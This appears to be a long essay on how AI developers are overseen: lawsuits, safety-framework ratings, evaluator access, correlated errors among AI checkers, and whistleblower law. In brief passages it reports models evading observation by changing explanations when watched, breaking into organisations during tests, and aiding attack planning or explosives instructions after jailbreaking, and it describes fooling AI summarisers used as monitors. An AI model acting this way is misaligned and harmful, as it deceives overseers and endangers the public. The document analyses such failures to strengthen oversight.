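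The lawsuit also addresses why the safeguards failed, a question that OpenAI's agreement with METR left out. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. No court has ruled on that claim yet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also covers why the safeguards failed, and OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check the report's key findings. METR did not see the report before publication and did not try to confirm it.

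### Holding a company to its own documents

The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, has used public documents to accuse OpenAI of violating California's SB 53. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will prevent catastrophes, and to follow it.

In February the group claimed that OpenAI had broken this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose cybersecurity risk OpenAI had rated "high". The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that rating, in case the model deceived people or sabotaged safety research, and that OpenAI did not seem to have applied them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and internal experts had found no such ability (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim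 it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI conceded that its wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure this kind of independence.

OpenAI therefore wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met it. That does not prove a violation. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

The group's complaint in September was simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a second framework, in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. The Midas Project could find no such ratings for GPT-5.6, its preview version or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which relays a report in *Fortune*. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework,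 which remained the basis of its approach to severe risks. The Midas Project objected that the older framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

This complaint is harder to answer, because a missing rating is easier to verify than the meaning of an ambiguous sentence. It also concerns a risk that had already materialized in the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI may have rated the models privately, and the Midas Project could not have known. When California sued OpenAI in November, it used state unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53.

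### Ratings and direct tests

Other groups grade developers' safety documents more systematically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards alone don't explain the low scores.

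The scoring shows where companies have left themselves discretion. Many frameworks say a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, without making clear who would decide. Several measure a model's risk relative to competitors' models, which would let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Most contain almost nothing on how the company would look for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

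Ratings can also show whether a company has weakened its promises, since anyone can compare two versions of a document, but they cannot show whether it keeps them. Anthropic's score did not prevent its models from breaking into three organisations during badly configured tests in 2026. Stelling and colleagues do not claim that it would have, and they note that written commitments may not reflect what a company actually does.

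An evaluator's grades also depend on its criteria. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave failing grades to two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, but cautioned that it was scoring self-governance, which is less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulated advanced AI. The index also gives a small example of one channel helping another. OpenAI was the only graded company that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it had done so only after journalists exposed its non-disparagement clauses.

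Direct tests can reveal behaviour that a safety framework could not, such as GPT-4.1 helping to plan an attack on a stadium. But a test covers only the situations that the testers think of, and a model may notice that it is being tested. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI found that Astra began to recognise when it was being watched and changed its explanations to suit the study. This makes good results harder to trust, though a bad result is still evidence of a failure. Testing a model also cannot show whether its developer ignored a warning from its staff, which only records or witnesses can reveal.

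### Who controls access

Terms of service allow a developer to cut off people who test its models. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones, and a company can find it hard to separate testing a competitor's model from learning how to copy it. In August 2025, the month the two companies published their joint exercise, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' models was standard practice. Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for safety tests and benchmarking, but Anthropic would decide which uses qualified.

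Independent researchers have less bargaining power than OpenAI. Testing a safeguard often means asking a model for something forbidden, which can get a researcher's account suspended. In March 2024 more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith and follow agreed rules.

Evaluators who work inside a company get much better evidence, but they usually have to show the company their findings before anyone else. Companies can legitimately use this review to correct mistakes or remove details that would help an attacker. But METR had also agreed that OpenAI could remove any non-public information from its findings there. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30, so METR had to paraphrase others.

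METR stated at the top of its report that OpenAI had not removed anything important without an explanation in the text. Such a statement helps readers judge how far to trust a redacted report, and a less favourable one would embarrass the company. It helps less when the redactions are as heavy as in METR's later report on Anthropic, because readers know how much is missing but still cannot check the conclusion.

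The evaluator's wish to be invited back is the hardest influence to detect. METR admits in a footnote that it was "consciously aware" that a harsh report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Few organisations admit to this pressure so openly, but it presumably affects any evaluator that needs a developer's consent. Laws requiring evaluations could remove some of it, but Anthropic's draft federal bill, as Wiblin describes it, would have barred states from imposing such requirements.

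## What if every checker uses the same AI models?

Evaluators with full access and no wish to please the developer can still all miss the same failure, so another checker helps only if it catches something the others miss. Testers caught Volkswagen's emissions cheating by driving its cars on the road. Ten more laboratories running the official test would not have caught it.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose k checkers look for a failure and each has the same chance, m, of missing it. In a share c of cases they stand or fall together, as if they were one checker. In the remaining cases they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all of them miss the failure is then:

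c·m + (1 − c)·m^k

If three checkers each miss 30% of failures and are fully independent (c = 0), only 2.7% of failures will get past all three. If c is 0.6, about 19% will (0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 2.7%).

| Overlap (c) | All 3 checkers miss | All 10 checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7% | 0.0006% |
| 0.3 | 10.9% | 9.0% |
| 0.6 | 19.1% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

When the overlap c is large, adding checkers helps very little, because the chance that all of them miss a failure can't fall below c·m, where m is each checker's miss rate. Better checkers help more. With c at 0.6, cutting each checker's miss rate from 30% to 20% lowers the chance that three checkers all miss a failure from 19% to 12%.

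### How often AI models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two AI models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. The data came from two public leaderboards, Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one hosted by Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

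The 60% on Helm is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas c in the formula depends on how often they are wrong about the same case. The match with the 0.6 in the example is a coincidence. Models whose failures overlap no more than chance predicts (c = 0) could still give the same wrong answer whenever both fail, while models that fail on exactly the same questions (c = 1) might always give different wrong answers. Only the overlap matters for detecting failures, because a failure gets past two checkers if both overlook it, even for different reasons.

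Kim and colleagues also ran a simulation that comes closer to the formula. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of those applicants were presumably poor candidates, so not all of the rejections were errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA. It starts from the fact that accurate models agree a lot simply because both are right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. CAPA removes this chance agreement:

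CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of zero means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. CAPA accounts for each model's confidence in each answer. It also differs from c because it treats two different wrong answers as disagreement.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes. When models graded written answers, they gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of the answers from one of Meta's Llama models, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test. An AI reviewer may therefore be most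 lenient towards mistakes it would have made itself.

Both studies drew on the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Two studies from 2026 measured the correlation between models' errors, which equals c under the formula's assumptions. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. On 400 general examples, the models were wrong 8% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.56. On 300 examples from a safety dataset, they were wrong 29% of the time, with a correlation of 0.60. The safety figures are close to those in the worked example, and under the formula they imply that all three models would be wrong together about 18% of the time. A majority vote of the three was right in 68% of the safety examples, slightly below the 71%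 average for a single model.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent models would have failed together on fewer than one in 1,000. To express the overlap, Kohli calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

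With a correlation of 0.39, nine models are worth 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar models could never raise that above 2.6. The shared-miss formula would have predicted that all nine models fail together on about 13% of items, but Kohli found that they did so on only 5.1%. Real models share misses in pairs and clusters rather than all at once, so the formula is probably too pessimistic about large groups.

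AI models make correlated errors in programming as well as on quiz questions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than would be expected by chance, and combining five of them by majority vote gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent.

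None of these studies asked models to find a failure that somebody had hidden. Errors in the answer key could also inflate the correlations, because a wrong entry marks every model that answered correctly as wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random errors to the key hardly changed the correlation among five weaker models, each tested with two styles of prompt. But the best models make few mistakes of their own, so a few errors in the key could affect their correlations more.

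### Similar models or hard questions?

Models might also fail together just because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative.

However, the only way to tell which questions were hard was to see which ones the models got wrong, so a blind spot shared by all the models would make the questions in it look hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. These models seemed unrelated until the analysis included other companies' models, which could answer some of the questions that OpenAI's could not. For Helm, the researchers could not decide whether the models shared blind spots or the questions were just hard. On the Hugging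 Face leaderboard, models clustered by who had built them, which question difficulty does not explain.

The reason models miss the same failure doesn't affect the chance that everybody misses it, but it does affect the remedy. A failure too subtle for any current model will get past all of them, even if their developers trained them separately. Switching to another company's model can get around a blind spot that comes from shared training, but a failure that is hard for every model calls for a different method, such as driving the car on the road.

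### When each user gains and the group loses

Economists and computer scientists use the word monoculture, borrowed from farming, to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The best-known theory comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), in which two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter, who judges independently of the other firm's recruiter, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in random order, each hiring the highest-ranked candidate still available.

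Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, an algorithm can be good enough that each of two firms does better by using it, whatever the other does, yet together they hire worse people than if both had used recruiters. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second has to take the next name on the same list, mistakes included, whereas its own recruiter would give it a fresh opinion.

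The loss can be small, about 4% in one example with three candidates. It disappears if the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, and sharing an algorithm does no harm under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

Neither paper is about detecting failures, and the theorem does not show that shared tools make detection worse. A candidate hired by one firm is unavailable to the other, whereas two newspapers can uncover the same fraud, and the public needs only one of them to do it. Sameness could therefore do much more harm in detection than in hiring. Suppose three checkers each miss 35% of failures with their own methods, or the same 25% with a shared tool. Each does better with the tool, but if their own methods were independent, the share of failures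 that all three miss would rise from about 4% to 25%.

The theory does carry over in one respect, since it shows that sensible individual choices can produce too much sameness. Competition might correct some of this. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) points out that an employer can profit by finding good candidates whom a common algorithm overlooks. A newspaper has a similar reason to look where its rivals' tools do not, because it can get a story they miss. An auditor has much less reason to, and may even be able to excuse a missed problem by pointing out that every other auditor uses the same tool.

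Raghavan helped start the debate about monoculture, but he and Hedden now think critics have overstated the danger. They are most persuaded by the objection to monoculture that people who share information explore less. If an option does badly by chance the first few times, everyone gives up on it, whereas separate groups are unlikely to all have the same bad luck. They proved that, given enough time, groups with separate information are more likely to generate enough evidence to identify the better of two options. A shared tool that ranks documents could cause the same problem. If it always ranks a certain kind of memo last, nobody reads those memos or learns that the ranking was wrong.

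### One summary, three institutions

Suppose a developer hands over 50,000 pages of records after an incident. Someone writes in one email that "the usual monitor workaround" is in place, meaning staff had switched off a safety check. A newspaper, the company's auditor and a regulator each use the same AI model to summarise the records, and each summary leaves out the email because it sounds routine. The newspaper publishes nothing, the auditor signs its report and the regulator closes the case, and each may be reassured that the other two found nothing either.

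Clean results from several institutions are less reassuring when the institutions rely on the same summary. Suppose there was a 20% chance beforehand that the records concealed a failure, each institution misses 30% of failures, and none raises false alarms. One clean result lowers the chance of a concealed failure to 7%. Three independent clean results lower it to 0.7%, but if c is 0.6, three clean results lower it only to 4.6%. If all three institutions rely entirely on the same summary, the chance is 7%, the same as after one clean result.

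Relying on the same model is riskier when a company is deliberately hiding a failure. A company that knew which model its overseers used could reword an incriminating report until the model's summary no longer mentioned the problem, and the same rewording would work on all of them. Using different models would not fully prevent this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes research finding that inputs designed to fool one model often fool others with a similar structure.

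The same overlap can occur inside a single company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that if similar models write, defend and test a piece of software, the first can introduce a flaw that the second misses and the third doesn't test for. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) similarly warns that if courts and other legal institutions all adopt one system, they could fail together, even if that system is more accurate than any alternative.

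### Other shared suppliers

Checkers can share suppliers as well as AI models. Meta and Google compete, but both had incidents in tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. A regulator comparing their test results might have treated them as separate evidence, although a mistake in Irregular's set-up could affect both. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron and many other companies, was a shared supplier on a larger scale.

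A shared supplier can also spread good news and warnings quickly. Once Irregular recognised its security problems, it could notify every developer concerned. But until then, working for several developers did not give it extra chances to notice the problems.

Some shared suppliers are hard to see. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one sold by Writer, another AI company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who bought both to get a second opinion would have gained little from the second model.

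### Can checkers be made more different?

Rewording the prompt seems to make little difference, since Kohli's panel was worth two to two and a half votes under all three prompts he tried. But all three asked the same question. A reporter might ask who knew about a fault, while an auditor asks whether the accounts match the bank's records, and these questions could lead the same model to read different pages. Giving the model interviews as well as emails might help for the same reason.

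Using different models works better if they differ in ability as well as brand. In Hossain and colleagues' general test, the errors of frontier models and weaker, freely downloadable ones had a correlation of only 0.07. For two checkers with miss rates m₁ and m₂ and error correlation ρ, the chance that both miss is:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If a frontier model is wrong 8% of the time, adding a second one like it, with errors correlated at 0.56, leaves both wrong in 4.8% of cases. Adding a weak model that is wrong 34% of the time leaves both wrong in only 3.6%. The weak model is the better second checker, although it would raise many more false alarms to investigate.

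However, weak models can make a majority vote less accurate. On the general examples, a mixed panel of 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. On the safety examples, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A majority vote is usually the wrong rule for detecting concealed failures, because one well-founded alarm should be enough for a person to investigate.

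Using different models does not always make up for lower accuracy. A shared tool has to miss less than 2.7% to beat three independent checkers that each miss 30%. But if the three are commercial models with a c of 0.6, the shared tool only has to miss less than 19%. Buying three similar products may therefore be worse than having everyone use the best one. In Kohli's tests, the best single model did about as well as the whole panel or better. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. For those tasks, checkers can use different models without losing accuracy.

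Human readers are probably the best source of different mistakes, although they also share biases. Hedden and Raghavan mention that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the models. The comparison may somewhat overstate the human advantage, because the correct answers were the majority view of 100 annotators. A person who reads only the AI's summary adds very little independence.

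One advantage of a shared model is that experts can audit it once for everybody. Hedden and Raghavan argue that bias is easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm instead of many interacting ones. If auditors found that a popular model misses euphemisms for disabled safety checks, one fix would help every newsroom and regulator using it. But an audit can test only for blind spots that the auditors think of, and the developer that must fix the model may also be the company under investigation.

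Hedden and Raghavan also suggest combining many algorithms into one shared system, which did better in their simulations than keeping the algorithms separate. They concede that building such a system may not be practical. It also needs algorithms that draw on different information. Kohli tried more sophisticated ways of combining his nine models' votes, but these recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

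Institutions could measure how often they miss the same failures by planting known ones in a set of documents, checking the set with their usual tools and comparing what each institution missed. They could also name the models they used, as METR did in its report on the Hugging Face attack, so that readers can tell whether a second check that finds no failures adds any evidence to the first.

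## What does the law protect?

A person who notices a failure that every AI tool missed may lose their job for reporting it. No federal law in the United States covers all private-sector whistleblowers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes how Congress has protected particular groups, such as railway workers and people who process food, and how states have added their own laws. Congress has not yet passed a whistleblower law for AI companies.

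Five questions decide whether a whistleblower law would help a particular person:

1. Who does the law cover? Some laws cover only employees, while others include contractors, former staff or people who work for a supplier.
2. What may they disclose? Some laws cover only violations of law, while others also cover dangers that are legal.
3. Whom may they tell? The usual answers are a manager, a regulator or a member of Congress, and seldom a journalist.
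4. How sure do they have to be? Most laws require a reasonable belief, so a whistleblower can be wrong as long as somebody with the same information could have thought the same.
5. What happens if the employer retaliates anyway? The whistleblower may get their job back, lost pay or damages. Much depends on who has to prove why the employer acted.

A whistleblower who fails on any of the first four never reaches the fifth. In an invented case adapted from one of LawAI's examples, an engineer at an outside testing firm evaluates an unreleased model under a contract between her firm and the developer. She finds that the model, with a little jailbreaking, gives excellent instructions for building conventional explosives and using them in a terrorist attack. The developer decides to release it anyway, which no law forbids. She tells a journalist, the developer complains to her firm, and the firm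 dismisses her.

### Dangers that are still legal

LawAI considers California's general whistleblower law the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers, most of which are headquartered there. The law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company. It does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law.

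This gap matters more for AI than for most industries because the technology changes faster than the law. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose own tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under competitive pressure, the company releases the model with safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. A prosecutor might find a charge that fits after a disaster, but an employee deciding whether to report the results beforehand can't count on there being one.

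Other American whistleblower laws already cover dangers that break no law. Illinois protects any employee who reports, in good faith, an activity that poses "a substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. Federal employees have similar protection. So do employees of federal contractors and subcontractors, who may report such a danger to a member of Congress, according to The National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors* (2026). That could help staff at AI developers that sell to the government, such as OpenAI, although a court might require some link between the danger and the government's contract.

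Reporting to Congress may have become more awkward for these employees. On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed an order requiring federal contractors to tell the White House immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. The order leaves the whistleblower laws in place, but if a congressional committee follows up an employee's tip by questioning the company about that work, the company must tell the White House.

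A legislature can also narrow the gap by making more dangerous conduct illegal. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework violates state law, and any employee in California can report that violation under section 1102.5. However, few employees would want to risk their jobs on a sentence as ambiguous as the one at issue in OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project.

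### Four laws compared

The table applies the five questions to SB 53 and three other measures: the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House), the draft Great American AI Act, and the European Union's whistleblower directive as it applies to the AI Act.

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Great American AI Act | EU directive |
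|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | The whole AI industry | Current and former staff, contractors, and people who work for contractors and suppliers |
| What | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53's rules for developers | Violations of federal law; serious dangers to which the company failed to respond appropriately; security weaknesses | Probably close to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Breaches of the AI Act |
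| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, some colleagues | Probably the same | Employer or authorities; the public in some cases |
| Belief | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Probably the same | Reasonable grounds |
| Remedy | Lawsuit, court orders, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages | Probably similar | Depends on the country; the employer must disprove retaliation |
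| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Pending in Congress | Discussion draft | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 |

The entries for the Great American AI Act are partly inferred. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page draft in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says it includes whistleblower provisions from bipartisan bills. Obernolte also introduced the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, so the two bills' whistleblower terms are probably similar. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the whistleblower section the draft's best-thought-out provision because it covers the whole industry, has no expiry date and gives employees rights they cannot sign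 away.

The same draft would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. DLA Piper thinks this could displace several states' laws on frontier developers. If SB 53's duties no longer applied, breaking them would not be a violation that anyone could report under section 1102.5. The draft would replace some of those duties with federal ones, including published safety frameworks and audits twice a year. Whether employees would gain overall depends on how well the federal duties match SB 53's.

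### How California narrowed its law

Critics think SB 53 protects too few people. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The bill first covered contractors as well as employees at frontier developers, but the final version covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

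That leaves out many likely witnesses. A programmer who notices an alarming server log while fixing something else may have no safety duties. Section 1102.5 would still protect the programmer for reporting a violation of law, but not for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

One change made the law broader. The early draft defined a critical risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage, and the final law lowered the number of people to 50. The harm must still come about in one of a few listed ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. LawAI complained that the draft's list left out a model that helps terrorists build conventional explosives, and the final list leaves it out too.

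SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee only has to show that reporting contributed to the punishment. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company and monthly updates on the company's response. These requirements meet part of what *Right to Warn* asked for in 2024.

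### The federal bill and its gaps

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to push for AI safety laws but is unsure what can pass under a Republican president.

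The bill mainly improves on California's general law by covering serious dangers, including those that no law forbids. It would also stop companies from using confidentiality agreements or compulsory private arbitration to take away these rights. A whistleblower would generally have six years to bring a claim.

In July 2026 two non-profits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), proposed a long list of amendments to the bill. Their analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), supports the bill but finds several gaps.

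The bill covers a contractor who works directly for the developer, but probably not an evaluator employed by a testing firm that the developer works with. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They point to a similar problem with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Senators Grassley and Patrick Leahy complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law, many because the person worked for a subsidiary rather than the listed company. Congress amended the law that year to cover subsidiaries. Narrow readings like these may help explain why Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the act's protections led more employees to expose fraud.

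Gitau and colleagues also want to delete the condition that a company has "failed to appropriately respond" to a danger. An employer could point to any response, however weak, and claim that the employee had no protection. The condition makes some sense, since a company that finds a danger in testing and fixes it has done its job. But an employee may not know what managers did about a warning, so it is unfair to make the employee's protection depend on it.

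The bill gives whistleblowers double back pay but does not mention shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 for Anthropic's engineers, 44% to 57% of it in equity. Doubling only the cash part would roughly make up for a year's total pay but would not replace several years of unvested shares. Courts have not settled whether unvested shares count as back pay, so Gitau and colleagues want the law to include them explicitly. They also want to protect workers on visas, who could lose the right to stay in the country along with their jobs.

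Another proposal would presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report. California already has a similar rule. An employee who expected to be fired for poor work could abuse the presumption by reporting something first, but the company could still win by showing records of the poor work.

The proposed penalties are much harsher than anything in the bill, which has no fines. A company could be fined up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, which is $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. Managers who deliberately retaliated could go to prison for up to a year, or up to five years if the whistleblower had reported a serious public danger. The fines would probably matter more, because a prosecutor would have to prove a manager's motive beyond reasonable doubt.

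### The evaluator who called a journalist

SB 53 would not protect the engineer from the testing firm, because she does not work for the developer. Conventional explosives are also not on the law's list of catastrophic risks, and the law does not cover telling a journalist. Section 1102.5 would not protect her either, because she reported no violation.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably cover the danger she found, although the developer could argue that adding a filter was an appropriate response. But the Act would not protect her, because she works for the testing firm, and it does not cover telling the press. If she had been a freelance contractor for the developer and had gone to Congress, she would have had a good claim.

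With the amendments from AIWI and CARMA, she would qualify for protection through her firm's written agreement, and the developer could be liable for pressing the firm to dismiss her. She could go to a journalist after official channels had failed to act within a reasonable time. She could go straight to one if she reasonably believed the danger was imminent and serious, or that an official report would be futile or lead to retaliation or the hiding of evidence.

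The Great American AI Act might protect an employee of a testing firm if the "whole industry" it covers includes such firms. But she would lose that protection by going to the press if the act only allows disclosures to the same recipients as the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

The engineer would be best protected in the EU. The directive covers people who work for a developer's contractors, and it protects public disclosure under conditions much like those that AIWI and CARMA propose. It applies only to breaches of EU law, so it would not cover a danger that broke none. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so releasing this model might well be a breach. She would not have to be right about that, as long as she had reasonable grounds to think so. The EU's AI Office, which oversees these models, also runs a channel for such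 reports. But national courts in Europe enforce the directive, so it offers little to someone who loses a job in San Francisco.

In all these systems, the engineer would be safer telling a regulator than a journalist. That is reasonable when regulators listen, but a whistleblower who can safely talk only to officials has no safe alternative if the officials get it wrong. When the *Financial Times* reported fraud at Wirecard, the German regulator filed a criminal complaint against the newspaper's journalists. The subpostmasters waited years for anyone in authority to believe them.

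US law already protects some public disclosures by federal employees, although Gitau and colleagues call such protection unprecedented in the United States. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 about a plan to cut security on long flights, and the government later fired him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the whistleblower law for federal employees could protect him, because no statute specifically prohibited what he had disclosed. Employees of AI companies have no equivalent federal right.

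### The newer bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three stronger AI bills under discussion in Congress by early December: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, but the original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

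Hashim and colleagues' account of the three bills does not mention whistleblowers, and neither does *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announces the SAFE AI Act. The drafts themselves may still cover them. *Legislation to control AI is promising* (Kyler, 2026), an opinion column, lists whistleblower protections among FRONTIER's requirements but gives no details of whom they would cover.

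The bills could still change who needs protection. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations to check models, so they would put more people in the position of the engineer in the example. The SAFE AI Act would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. If those evaluators were federal employees, they would be covered by the same whistleblower law as MacLean, although a separate criminal law bars federal employees from revealing trade secrets.

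The Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a simpler bill from October that would protect current and former staff of organisations under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, which includes most American businesses. The bill is not specific to AI, so it would probably cover AI developers without needing to define the term.

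Some states have also passed or tried to pass protections. In *United States*, Tam describes a Connecticut law that focuses on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protections. In Utah, a bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter calling it "unfixable". The White House objected to the whole bill, which also required safety plans and incident reports, so the letter is weak evidence that it opposes whistleblower protection in particular.

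### Trade secrets and spies

The AI industry has resisted whistleblower protection less than most other regulation. Bullock and Arnold note that it requires almost no work from companies, which only have to refrain from retaliating. Even some prominent critics of AI regulation, including the investor Martin Casado, reacted favourably to SB 53's whistleblower provisions.

Theft is the more serious worry, because if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could hire a competitor's engineer and acquire the competitor's secrets under cover of whistleblowing. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help someone reproduce it. These risks are good reasons to protect reports to regulators more readily than reports to the press. They are weaker reasons to forbid all public disclosure, since an engineer could tell a journalist that the model helps people build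 bombs without handing over the prompts that make it do so.

Trade secret law does not fully protect even an employee who goes to a regulator. Since 2016, federal law has let people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reveals technical details of a danger that breaks no law falls outside this exception. A new law could bar the company from firing the employee but still let it sue them over the secret. Any bill that protects reports of such dangers should therefore extend the exception to cover them.

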